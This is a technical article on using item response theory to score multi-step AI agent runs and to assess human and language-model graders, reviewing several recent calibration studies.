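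Verhelst and Verstralen (2008) give a numerical proof in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*. Their item begins with an addition and a division, (1/2 + 0.25)/0.03. The last step is to take the square root of the result in one version, and to solve an integral that almost no 15-year-old could solve in another. In both versions, among people of one particular ability, 10% fail the addition, 45% fail the division, and 45% get both right. With the square root, two thirds of this last group also get the last step right, so 15% of all the people score 2 and 30% score 3. With the integral, practically all of the last group score 2.

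The division is the same in both versions, and the same share of people get past it. But its partial credit parameter depends only on how many people score 1 and how many score 2. When the last step is the square root, 45% score 1 and 15% score 2, so the parameter is ln 3, or 1.10, above these people's ability. When the last step is the integral, 45% get each score, so the parameter equals their ability. Changing the last step therefore changes the apparent difficulty of the division.

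The same thing happens in the pipeline. Suppose the maintainers add much stricter tests, and the chance that a fix passes them falls from 0.8 to 0.05. Writing a fix is no harder than before, so of 1,000 runs, 540 still attempt one and 270 succeed. Under the old tests, 216 of those 270 scored 4 and 54 stayed at 3. Under the new tests, about 256 stay at 3. The partial credit parameter for a score of 3 therefore drops from ln(270/54) = 1.61 to ln(270/256.5) = 0.05.

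If the steps really follow the sequential model, the general relation at a given ability is

δ_k = β_k − ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability of passing the next step. The easier the next step, the more runs pass through score k without stopping, and the larger δ_k becomes. Since p rises with ability, no fixed δ_k can be right for every test taker, so the partial credit model can't hold exactly for a task of this kind.

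The graded threshold has the opposite weakness. Stricter tests don't change it, because a run that scores 3 or 4 counts as a success either way. But if the old tests stay and the fault becomes harder to reproduce, so that only 30% of runs reproduce it instead of 90%, then only 90 runs in 1,000 reach a score of 3 and the threshold rises to ln(910/90) = 2.31.

| Parameter for a score of 3 | Original pipeline | Stricter tests | Fault harder to reproduce |
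|---|---|---|---|
| Graded response, b | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| Partial credit, δ | 1.61 | 0.05 | 1.61 |
| Sequential, β | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequential parameter stays at 0 because it depends only on the runs that attempt a fix. The graded threshold is still useful, since it measures how able an agent must be to get this far from the start. The partial credit parameter is the most likely of the three to mislead. A trainer who mistook it for step difficulty and used it to set the reward for a fix would give a large reward while the tests were easy and almost none once they became strict.

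Few people now defend the step interpretation. Tutz reports that Masters's later account treats the comparison of two neighbouring scores as central to the model. Andrich, who disagrees with Tutz about much else, also rejects the step interpretation, partly because the probability of any score depends on all the parameters.

The process that the partial credit model does describe is harder to identify. Andrich showed that the model follows from an odd experiment. A person attempts independent pass-or-fail tasks in a fixed order, and the experimenter discards every result in which a pass follows a failure, then counts the passes in each remaining result. These counts follow the partial credit model exactly, but graders don't discard results this way. Tutz looked for a convincing process behind the model in *On the Construction of Adjacent Categories Latent Trait Models from Binary Variables*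 (2018) and did not find one. Verhelst and Verstralen offer a more practical justification, which is that the model can describe the sum of several separate marks even when those marks depend on each other.

### Parameters out of order

The pipeline's partial credit parameters fall from 1.61 for a score of 3 to −1.39 for a score of 4. Psychometricians call such parameters disordered. A score of 3 is more likely than 2 only when ability is above 1.61, and more likely than 4 only when ability is below −1.39. No ability level meets both conditions, so 3 is never the most likely score.

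Such reversals are common in real data. The manual page for *irt pcm*, a command in the statistics program Stata, fits the model to 2,941 people's answers to eight questions, such as how a dog and a lion are alike. Each answer scores 0, 1 or 2. Four of the eight questions have reversed parameters. The most extreme has values of 1.89 and −1.45, and the model gives a partially correct answer to it a probability of at most 11% at any ability, so people usually either saw the similarity or missed it.

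Andrich regards disorder as a fault in the scale. If an exam has the grades fail, pass, credit and distinction, the boundary between pass and credit ought to lie below the boundary between credit and distinction. Reversed parameters would put a student on the border of a credit above a student on the border of a distinction. Andrich also argues that the order of the grades should be a finding about the assessment, and that assuming a model with ordered scores doesn't establish it. On this view, the parameters are a test of the scoring guide, which the guide fails if they are reversed.

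*The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy* (Adams, Wu and Wilson, 2012) replies that the order of the parameters is separate from the order of the scores. Whenever the data fit the model, a higher score indicates higher ability, whatever order the parameters are in, because the odds of scoring k instead of k − 1 always increase with θ. A reversal reflects how many people get each score. *Step Disordering and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* (Linacre, 1991) gives the simplest cause, a middle score that covers a narrow range of performance. Measurement error will often put even a person in the centre of that range into one of the neighbouring scores. Linacre sees no reason for concern if the scale makes sense conceptually.

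The disagreement is about what δ_k stands for. It is defined by comparing only two scores and leaving out all the others, which doesn't make it a boundary between two grades. If it were one, Andrich's objection would be compelling, because boundaries in the wrong order make no sense. In *Rasch-Andrich Thresholds and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds* (1992), Masters accepts that the parameters can take any order and are not thresholds in the usual sense. Masters recommends combining them to find, for each score, the ability at which a person has an even chance of reaching that score or a higher one. For the pipeline, these abilities are −1.46, −0.08, 0.40 and 0.52. Abilities found this way are always in order, and the last two here are close together because most runs that write a working fix also pass the tests.

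Disorder is still worth investigating, because a score that hardly anyone gets adds little information. One of Muraki's mathematics items had a middle score that only 1% of students received, and another had six possible scores, one of which nobody received. The Stata manual suggests that a reversal may point to a problem with the item or with how raters graded it. But the reversal in the pipeline is harmless, since it only reflects how easy the last step is.

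You can check the guide directly by comparing how agents that score 2 on this task and agents that score 3 do on other tasks. If the agents with a 3 do no better, the two levels are probably either in the wrong order or not meaningfully different.

The effect of merging a rare score with its neighbour depends on the model. In the graded response model, merging removes one threshold and leaves the others unchanged. Merged scores from a partial credit model generally no longer follow that model, so the analyst has to refit it and may find that it fits worse. In the pipeline, merging 3 and 4 would also give a finished repair the same score as one that fails other tests.

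### When the total score is enough

The partial credit model shares an attractive property with the Rasch model: a plain total of the points holds all the evidence about ability. Statisticians call such a total a sufficient statistic. To see why it is sufficient, multiply the model's probabilities for all the tasks, as local independence allows. The result has the form

exp(Tθ) × (a part that depends only on the δs and the scores) / (a part that is the same for every set of scores)

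where T is the total number of points. Ability and the individual scores meet only in exp(Tθ). Two agents with the same total on the same tasks therefore get the same ability estimate, however they earned their points.

This is convenient for anyone who has to report a single number. Among test takers with the same total, the probability of each set of scores does not depend on ability, so an analyst can also estimate the task parameters without assuming anything about the test takers' ability. In Muraki's version, as with right-or-wrong marks, the total has to weight each score by its task's discrimination.

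The cost is that the estimate ignores where the points came from. Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks with the same properties as the pipeline. One agent finishes the first task and never reproduces the fault in the second, for scores of 4 and 0. The other agent finds both causes but writes no fix, for scores of 2 and 2. The most likely abilities under the three models are:

| Model | Scores of 4 and 0 | Scores of 2 and 2 |
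|---|---|---|
| Graded response | −0.45 | 0.42 |
| Partial credit | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The graded response model gives the consistent agent a higher ability estimate. A score of 0 is strong evidence of low ability because 90% of the current policy's runs do better, and the other agent's one success doesn't outweigh it. The sequential model rates the agent that finished a task higher, because it passed four steps and failed one, while the consistent agent passed four and failed two. The partial credit model rates them equally because both have four points. Two tasks are far too few to rank agents, since the partial credit estimate has a standard error of about 0.55, but the same differences between the models could affect a ranking based on many tasks.

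The right ranking depends on what the scores represent. If each task is a chain of steps, the sequential estimate makes the best use of the record. If the scores are grades for finished products, a very poor product should count heavily, as it does in the graded response model. Samejima argued in 1969 against choosing a model just because its total score is a sufficient statistic, since a computer can estimate ability from the whole pattern of scores, which is even easier now. The strongest reason to use totals today is that the scoring guide defines the score as a sum of separate points.

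### Matching the model to the scoring guide

The pipeline's scoring guide lets runs skip levels, so the sequential model is a less clear choice than it first appears. Under the sequential formula, the run that restored an older library counts as having passed every step, including one it never attempted. If such runs are rare, the step difficulties are still a good approximation. If they are common, β_1 no longer measures how hard it is to reproduce the fault, and the graded response model describes the guide better.

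Samejima pointed out that items in the same test can follow different models as long as they all measure the same ability on the same scale. An evaluation could therefore include a repair job, a written analysis and a list of small independent chores, each with a model suited to what its score records.

| What the score records | Example | Model | What the parameter means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
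| Ordered steps that can block each other | A repair in which an agent can't write a fix without finding the cause | Sequential | How hard a step is for runs that reach it | Runs skip steps or do them in another order |
| Quality levels of one product | A proof that a grader marks as a whole from 0 to 7 | Graded response | The ability that gives an even chance of this level or better | Different levels depend on different skills |
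| A sum of separate criteria | A report that earns a point for each required section | Partial credit, or Muraki's version if tasks differ in discrimination | The ability at which two neighbouring totals are equally likely | Someone reads the parameter as the difficulty of a criterion |

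## Fitting the model to AI runs and checking its assumptions

The pipeline's parameters were easy to work out because every run came from one policy, whose ability defined zero on the scale. An analyst comparing many agents has to estimate both their abilities and the difficulty of the steps from the same scores.

### Estimating difficulty without knowing ability

Treating every ability as one more unknown works badly. Each new agent adds another number to estimate, and the errors in those numbers distort the difficulties however many agents take the test. The standard solution, marginal maximum likelihood, replaces the list of abilities with a distribution. It looks for the parameters that make the observed scores most probable on average over that distribution:

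1. Lay a grid over the ability scale, for example from −4 to 4. Assume a share of test takers at each grid point, and guess the item parameters.
2. For each test taker, calculate how probable its scores are at every grid point. Multiply by the share at that point and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
3. Sum these weights over all test takers, which gives an estimated number of attempts and passes at each grid point. Fit each item's curves to those numbers.
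4. Go back to 2 with the new parameters, and stop when they no longer change.

Suppose the grid has only three points, −1, 0 and 1, with 25%, 50% and 25% of the agents, and one agent scores 4 on the pipeline. Under the sequential model, the probability of a 4 is 0.04, 0.22 and 0.52 at the three points. The analyst multiplies each probability by the share of agents at that point and rescales the results to sum to 1. The agent then counts as 0.04 of a test taker at −1, 0.44 at 0 and 0.52 at 1. Its scores on other tasks would sharpen these weights. Once the parameter estimates stop changing, the analyst holds them fixed and estimates each agent's ability from its own scores.

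Verhelst and Verstralen note that one task is not enough to test the partial credit model. The model can match the scores on a single task exactly, as it did for the pipeline.

### A few dozen systems instead of thousands of students

Exam boards calibrate their questions on thousands of students. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) had only 192 language models, though that is many for AI research. They fitted two-parameter curves to the models' pass-or-fail results on 5,067 items from eight safety benchmarks.

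With so few test takers, an item can easily separate the models perfectly by chance, so that every model above some ability passes and every model below it fails. The fit then keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so the estimated discrimination grows without limit. To measure this effect, the researchers split the models into random halves and fitted each half separately. Much of the highest items' estimated discrimination turned out to be due to chance. On one benchmark, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of it in the second, and on another they kept 38%.

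The usual remedy is to fit the model with a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely. With priors, the same items kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a prior that puts 95% of discriminations between about 0.4 and 2.7. Priors stabilize the estimates, but they add no information about which items really have high discrimination.

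In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted four parameters per item to pass-or-fail results from only 12 models on 41,871 items. Twelve pass-or-fail results can form 4,096 patterns, so on average more than ten items share each pattern, and items with the same pattern cannot be distinguished from the data. The researchers reported that the parameters were stable, because estimates from random subsets of the items had correlations of 0.74 to 0.95 with estimates from the full set. But every fit used the same 12 models, so this test does not show how much the estimates would change with 12 different ones.

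Running the same systems more often helps with only part of the problem. Fifty runs of one agent measure its pass rates but provide no evidence about discrimination, which describes how pass rates differ between agents of different ability. Pass rates are also less certain late in a task, because fewer runs get that far. Of 50 pipeline runs by the current policy, only 13 or 14 would reach the tests. The standard error of that step's difficulty would then be about 0.68, so if the true pass rate were 80%, the estimate could fall anywhere from roughly 51% to 94%.

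An alternative is to treat each rollout as a test taker and estimate its quality. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) did this for 48 rollouts per prompt as part of a method for turning verdicts into rewards. They also checked how reliable pass rates are when based on eight rollouts, their group size in training. Pass rates from two separate groups of eight correlated at 0.94 or more over all criteria, but only at about 0.71 over the criteria they classed as uncertain, which matter most for telling rollouts apart. The zero and unit of a scale built this way describe only the spread of one policy's work on one task.

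### What researchers have fitted so far

The work closest to long agent tasks uses pass-or-fail results. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Rasch model, with one difficulty per task, to public results from four coding benchmarks. It then trained a second model to predict a task's difficulty from its description, its tests, a reference solution and the state of the code. The predictions were scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing gives 0.5. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the predictions reached 0.84, compared with 0.72 from each agent's average success rate alone and 0.95 from a fit that had seen all the results. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark entirely new to the model, the best predictions reached only 0.70, against 0.91 for the fit with all the results, so they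 are a rough first guess there.

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into two parts:

ability of the agent = ability of the model + ability of the scaffold

The scaffold is the software around the model, such as its tools and instructions. For combinations of model and scaffold that never appeared together in the data used for fitting, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified was 0.93, close to the 0.95 for a fit that included them. This is useful because leaderboards rarely include the same combinations. The sum could also replace θ in any of the ordered-score formulas, but the researchers mention the graded response and partial credit models only as future work.

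Continuous scores need another formula. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models*, present LEGO-IRT, which assumes that the log-odds of a score y between 0 and 1 follow a normal distribution:

ln(y / (1 − y)) ~ Normal(aθ − b, σ²)

They fitted the test model to results from 70 AI models on five benchmarks. Three benchmarks had pass-or-fail results, and the other two, for translation and summarization, used measures of text similarity. In the test model, each AI model has a general ability plus an offset for each benchmark or measure.

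Ordered-score models avoid two problems that would arise from dividing the pipeline's scores by 4 and using this formula. First, nearly a third of the current policy's runs score 0 or 4, which would become 0 or 1 and have infinite log-odds. Second, the formula treats the distances between scores as meaningful, so the arbitrary decision to give every step one point would affect the measurement.

Two projects calibrate rubric criteria. Chen and colleagues looked for the criteria that reveal most about ability, using yes-or-no verdicts on systems' outputs. Most of their datasets covered 6 to 15 systems. On one set of financial tasks, 49 well-chosen criteria reproduced the full ranking as well as 131 random ones did, with a correlation of 0.95. They fitted the graded response model only as a side check, with mixed results.

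In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), the test takers are documents that a search engine might return. A judge compares the documents found for each query and also answers the same five yes-or-no questions about every document. The easiest question, whether the topic fits, has a difficulty of −2.57, and the hardest, whether the treatment is thorough, has a difficulty of 4.12. The shared questions put documents from different queries on a common scale, which comparisons within each query can't do. Adding them raised the correlation between the average score of a query's documents and their average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80.

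| Work | Test takers | Scores | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 language models | Pass or fail | Two-parameter logistic |
| Zhou and colleagues | 12 language models | Pass or fail | Logistic with four parameters per item |
| Ge and colleagues | Coding agents | Pass or fail | Rasch |
| Liao and colleagues | 70 language models | Continuous, and pass or fail | Normal model of log-odds; logistic |
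| Chen and colleagues | 6 to 15 systems in most datasets | Yes or no | Two-parameter logistic |
| Schmidt and colleagues | Documents | Yes or no | Two-parameter logistic |

Researchers have rarely fitted ordered-score models to the steps of agent runs. When they apply the graded response model to AI, the scores are usually ratings. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses it to study how a judge's ratings shift when the wording of its prompt changes, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses it on models' answers to personality-style questionnaires with seven-point scales. With so few precedents, anyone who fits the sequential model to agent runs has to check its assumptions with particular care. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main ones: the right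 number of abilities, local independence, items that fit, and parameters that hold for different groups of test takers.

### One ability or several

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each model's ability on every benchmark separately, then asked how many underlying abilities could explain the correlations among those estimates. A single ability explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Averaging the two scores would hide that conflict, and a model could raise its safety average by refusing more requests of every kind.

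In agent tasks, diagnosis and coding may be different abilities. To check, the analyst can estimate one ability from the diagnostic steps of many tasks and another from the coding steps, then compare them across agents. The coding estimates should use only the runs that reached coding, because otherwise a failed diagnosis would lower both estimates. If the two estimates differ by no more than their errors would explain, a single ability is enough. With 12 agents, though, this comparison may miss even a large difference.

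### Why steps and similar criteria break independence

Yen's Q3 is a common check of local independence that measures correlations between items that ability does not explain. The analyst subtracts the pass probability predicted from each test taker's estimated ability from their actual result on each item, then correlates these differences for each pair of items. Many analysts investigate pairs with correlations above 0.2. In *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), two pairs of questions exceeded this in size, at 0.24 and −0.23, and the researchers dismissed the negative correlation after looking at the content of the questions.

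Ordinary benchmarks pass this check easily. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that only 1% of question pairs on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and 0.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exceeded the 0.2 threshold. The questions in these benchmarks are separate, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next.

The steps of one task are not independent, because a failed step can block the next. If each pipeline step counts as its own item, the correlations between neighbouring steps across the current policy's runs are 0.36, 0.56 and 0.86, even though every run has the same ability. Early luck, good or bad, can also affect the rest of a run, for example when the agent happens to open the right file first. Running the agent again does not remove this dependence, because it arises within each run.

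Giving each rollout its own quality can account for some of the effect of such early luck. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, which come from written answers rather than agent runs, quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. The rest was concentrated in pairs of criteria with similar wording. Verdicts moved together too closely in 14% to 24% of those pairs, depending on the dataset, compared with 10% to 12% in simulated data that satisfied independence exactly. Pairs with little wording in common showed no excess.

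The simulation matters because small samples produce leftover correlations even when independence holds, so the fixed threshold of 0.2 can raise false alarms. Schmidt and colleagues report a mean absolute correlation of 0.12 after calibration, down from 0.60 in the raw verdicts, and conclude that their criteria meet the independence assumption. That is reassuring about the typical pair, but a low mean can hide a strongly correlated pair. Chen and colleagues left the independence check for later.

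### Overstated precision

A small rubric shows the problem with ignoring such dependence. Suppose it has five different criteria, each with a discrimination of 1, and a run has a probability of one half of passing each. Each verdict then carries 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 units of information about quality, so the five together carry 1.25 units. The standard error is one over the square root of that total, or 0.89.

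Now the author adds three rewordings of the first criterion, which always get the same verdict as the original. A model that assumes independence counts eight criteria, or 2 units of information, and gives a standard error of 0.71. But the rewordings add no information, and they make the estimate worse because the verdict on the first criterion now moves the total by four points. The variance of the total is 4² × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 = 5, while its expected value rises by 2 points per unit of quality. The true standard error is therefore √5 / 2, or about 1.12. The analyst believes the longer rubric is more precise than the original, when it is less precise.

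### Grouping criteria into testlets

Psychometricians call a group of related items a testlet and often score it as one item. Verhelst and Verstralen proved that the partial credit model suits such totals. Take two criteria with easiness β₁ and β₂, and a term β₁₂ for their tendency to be met together. The four possible results have probabilities proportional to:

| Verdicts | Total | Proportional to |
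|---|---|---|
| Neither met | 0 | 1 |
| Only the first met | 1 | exp(θ + β₁) |
| Only the second met | 1 | exp(θ + β₂) |
| Both met | 2 | exp(2θ + β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂) |

Adding the two rows with a total of 1 gives exp(θ) times a constant, and the last row is exp(2θ) times another constant. This is the form of the partial credit model, in which the term for each total k is exp(kθ) times a number that does not depend on ability. The dependence term becomes part of the parameters for the totals. This holds for any number of criteria and any pattern of interactions, so the analyst does not have to work out which criteria affect which. If the criteria are independent and follow the Rasch model, grouping them loses no information about ability.

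The proof requires that the groups not overlap and that their totals be independent of each other once ability is fixed. The interactions must also stay the same at every ability. Steps that strictly block each other, like the pipeline's, violate this last condition and need the sequential model.

Grouping also does not automatically correct for duplicate criteria, because the plain partial credit model gives every point the same weight. Four copies of one criterion would still count four times. Muraki's version, which estimates a discrimination for each group, can correct this. In the example above, the group of four copies would get a discrimination of one quarter, and the standard error would return to 0.89. Verhelst and Verstralen warn that testlets may need different discriminations, or more than one ability. When two criteria always get the same verdict, deleting one is simpler than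 fitting Muraki's version.

Before merging any flagged pairs, the analyst should look at their pattern, because a second ability also produces correlations. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies these models to university grades, found more violations of independence in simulated data with two abilities than in data with one, whichever model it fitted. A few isolated pairs suggest overlapping criteria, while large blocks, such as all the coding steps across many tasks, suggest a missing ability that merging would hide.

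### Parameters for other systems

A difficulty is useful for comparing systems only if it is the same for all of them. Agents can easily break this assumption. If one scaffold runs the tests automatically after every change and another leaves that to the model, agents of equal ability will find the last step of the pipeline easier under the first scaffold. Ge and colleagues expect their simple sum of model and scaffold to become less accurate as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds.

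Liao and colleagues tested whether item difficulties carry over to new models. They calibrated the items on 65 models, then compared the ranks of five held-out models with their ranks in a fit to all 70. On the summarization benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank differed by 1.2 places on average, compared with 8.4 places when they ranked models by average score on random subsets. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest held-out model, using the calibrated difficulties did worse than using average scores (5.4 places against 2.0), so difficulties may carry over less well to systems at the edge of the calibrated range. A policy also moves through that range during training, which may change some difficulties more than others.

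### Checks before trusting a fit

The number of systems limits what any check can reveal. Chen and colleagues compared giving all items the same discrimination with estimating it separately for each item. They used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, and equal discriminations did better on both in five of six datasets. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had far more systems, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. Chen and colleagues' result probably reflects a lack of evidence, since 6 or 15 systems are rarely enough to show that two items differ in discrimination.

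| Check | Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Count the runs that reach each step, and the systems that pass and fail it | Only a handful of runs, or the same result for every system | Collect more runs, add systems of different ability, or merge levels |
| Compare equal with separate discriminations | The extra parameters do not improve predictions of new results | Keep the discriminations equal |
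| Fit two random halves of the systems separately | Steps change order, or steep items become flat | Use stronger priors and report wider errors |
| Compare leftover correlations with data simulated from the fitted model | Some pairs lie far outside the simulated range, or results are more predictable than the model allows | Delete duplicates, form testlets, or use the sequential model |
| Estimate ability from different kinds of steps | The estimates disagree by more than their errors | Report separate abilities |
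| Fit each scaffold or model family separately | One step's difficulty shifts while the others stay in place | Leave that step out of comparisons between the groups |
| Predict the scores of runs held out of the fit | Some scores are much more or less common than predicted | Try another model or revise the scoring guide |

A model may pass the fit checks and still be too imprecise for a ranking. On a set of legal tasks, Chen and colleagues could tell the two outputs apart in only 10% of pairs, so they chose not to rank the outputs finely. If the model fails the checks and no repair works, the analyst can still report how often each agent got each score and how often it passed each step it reached.

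## Grading the runs: how reliable human and model graders are

So far, we have taken the scores as given in every estimate. In the pipeline task, a program can rerun the tests, but a grader has to read the agent's final report and decide whether it names the true cause. If one grader accepts "a problem with dates" and another requires the exact line of code, the same run gets a 2 from the first and a 1 from the second. An analyst who doesn't account for which grader scored each run will mistake a difference between graders for a difference between agents.

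### Separating the work from the grader

Eckes's *Rater effects* defines three well-documented distortions in grading. Severity means marking consistently lower than other graders or a benchmark, and testing specialists generally consider it the most widespread and damaging of the three. Central tendency means bunching marks around the middle of the scale. Halo means giving similar marks on unrelated criteria, often because of one overall impression. Many examiners of the surgical students seem to have done this.

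The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009) analyzes data from a test of German as a foreign language, in which 18 trained specialists marked essays by 307 candidates on a scale from 2 to 5. Two of them, Raters 13 and 03, marked the same 21 essays. They gave the same mark to only five, and Rater 03 gave the higher mark to all the others. Their marks still had a correlation of 0.66, because they ranked the essays in much the same order and correlation doesn't measure severity. Agreement can also mislead, because raters may agree when they are both severe. Rater 13 agreed with Rater 16 on 12 of 20 essays, but they were the two most severe raters in the group.

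The many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989, extends the partial credit formula with a severity for each grader:

log[P(X = k) / P(X = k − 1)] = θ − δ_i − λ_j − τ_k

Here θ is the candidate's ability, δ_i the difficulty of criterion i, λ_j the severity of grader j, and τ_k the difficulty of getting a mark of k instead of k − 1. Raising the grader's severity by one unit lowers the odds of a higher mark as much as lowering the candidate's ability by one unit.

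In the German test, severities covered 4.64 units, nearly a third of the range of the candidates' abilities. Rater 13 had a severity of 2.09 and Rater 03 a severity of −2.01. Suppose each of them gives one candidate a 4 on every criterion. From a grader of average severity, a 4 is the typical mark for abilities between −0.06 and 3.76, and the middle of that band is 1.85. The adjusted abilities are therefore:

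| Grader | Mark | Calculation | Adjusted ability | Typical mark from an average grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 13 | 4 | 1.85 + 2.09 | 3.94 | 5 |
| Rater 03 | 4 | 1.85 − 2.01 | −0.16 | 3 |

The same mark becomes a 5 for one candidate and a 3 for the other. Both candidates' abilities are just outside the band for a 4, so a second opinion would still be useful.

The adjustment requires overlap in the essays that graders mark. If Rater 13 had marked only one school's essays and Rater 03 only another's, it would be impossible to tell a harsh grader from a weak school. In the German test, one extra grader therefore marked two essays from each of the other 17 graders' piles.

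The model adjusts for severity automatically, but not for central tendency or halo. Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, a manual page for software that fits the model, says the analyst has to estimate separate τ values for each grader to find central tendency. Jin and Eckes (2022) found that infit, a standard check of how consistently a grader marks, does not reveal central tendency. Eckes and Jin (2022) list two simple signs of halo: high correlations between criteria, and little variation in one candidate's marks across criteria. Neither proves halo, since good candidates tend to do well on everything.

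In training, a grader who scores every run one point too low does no harm if that grader marks the whole group, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean. Splitting a group between graders does cause harm. Suppose eight rollouts are equally good, but one grader gives four of them a 3 and a stricter grader gives the other four a 2. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the first four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1.

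### Language models as graders

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that testing frameworks treat an automated grader as another rater and require its users to demonstrate its agreement, severity and fairness. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined these properties in 12 LLM judges, which all graded the same 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, Llama 3.3 70B marked 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 189 points below them. Their correlations with the human scores were nearly identical (0.50 and 0.53), so correlation alone would not have revealed the 219-point gap between them. On four sets of English essays, the judges' average marks spanned 15–33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

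Changing the version of a judge can affect marks as much as changing the judge. Moving from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average mark by 133 points. Someone tracking a class or a policy across that update would have seen marks fall sharply even though performance had not.

Sunkavalli also tested correcting each judge's scores by their average difference from the human scores. Estimating that difference from 10 essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it only to 160, because the remaining error came from disagreement about particular essays. Having the same judge grade an essay again doesn't fix that disagreement, since repetition makes a mark more stable but not more accurate. On some essay sets, judges were also too generous to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones, so no single correction could fix both.

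Severity can also vary between criteria. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted the many-facet model to nine language models' answers to ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, a model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than expected, but were generally stricter on the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide. A judge could likewise be lenient about whether a diagnosis is right and strict about whether a report is clear.

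*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sending people only the cases on which model judges disagree would miss many of the cases on which people disagree. The researchers fitted the same statistical model separately to human and machine marks for 1,600 news summaries, then estimated how hard each summary was to mark from how far its marks differed from the fitted values. The quality estimates for three human experts and the seven largest judges had a rank correlation of 0.69, but the difficulty estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.09. Part of that gap may be noise, because three experts give only a rough measure of difficulty.

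### Does a judge agree with itself?

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* tests judges without human marks. The researchers gave seven judges four versions of each grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They then fitted a graded response model, treating the texts as test takers and the four versions of the prompt as test items. Each version has its own discrimination and thresholds, but each text has a single quality value, θ, across all four.

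The fit gives two measures. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between texts instead of uncertainty in the estimates, and the researchers require at least 0.7. The second measure is prompt consistency, C_V. For each prompt, the researchers calculate how much estimated quality varies among texts with the same score, then average this over the scores. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean, and the researchers accept values up to 0.1.

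No judge passed both tests on every criterion. GPT-4o did well at judging the relevance of summaries, with a C_V of 0.05 and a reliability of 0.92. Trivial edits to the prompt greatly changed GPT-4o-mini's marks for whether summaries were consistent with their sources (C_V of 0.92). All seven judges failed the reliability test when marking, yes or no, whether dialogue was understandable (0.34 to 0.53).

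Better instructions often helped. When GPT-4o marked the naturalness of dialogue, detailed instructions reduced C_V from 0.28 to 0.10, and asking the model to reason first reduced C_V to 0.01. But the same two changes raised Llama 4 Scout's C_V for coherence from 0.33 to 0.53. Using five marks instead of three raised reliability to at least 0.90 on all three criteria tested, but using seven brought no consistent further gain.

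C_V would hardly change if a rewording made a judge one point stricter on everything, because the same texts would still share a score. An analyst should therefore compare average marks too. Judges can also be consistent without being accurate. On images, reliability was between 0.80 and 0.96, yet the judges' marks had almost no correlation with people's.

### What an official answer contributes

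*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) reports a much more favourable result. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

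Which answer was being graded explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which judge was grading explained 0.2%. More reasoning effort raised what an answer earned by up to 14.3 percentage points but changed what a judge gave by at most 0.6. The judges for Sunkavalli's essays were far less interchangeable:

| Source of variance in scores | Lin's exam answers | Sunkavalli's essays |
|---|---|---|
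| The work, including its topic | 95.6% | 60.2% |
| The judge's overall severity | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Everything else, such as a judge's view of one answer | 4.3% | 23.1% |

The studies differ in more than the kind of work. Lin used judges from two model families, while Sunkavalli used judges from four providers. Lin also averaged three gradings, which removes some random variation. But Lin isolated one cause, the guidance given to judges, by having them regrade the same answers to 12 of the questions with less of it. Reliability, measured as the intraclass correlation (the share of score variance that comes from differences between answers), was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, so the detailed criteria made no measurable difference. Without the official answer, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points.

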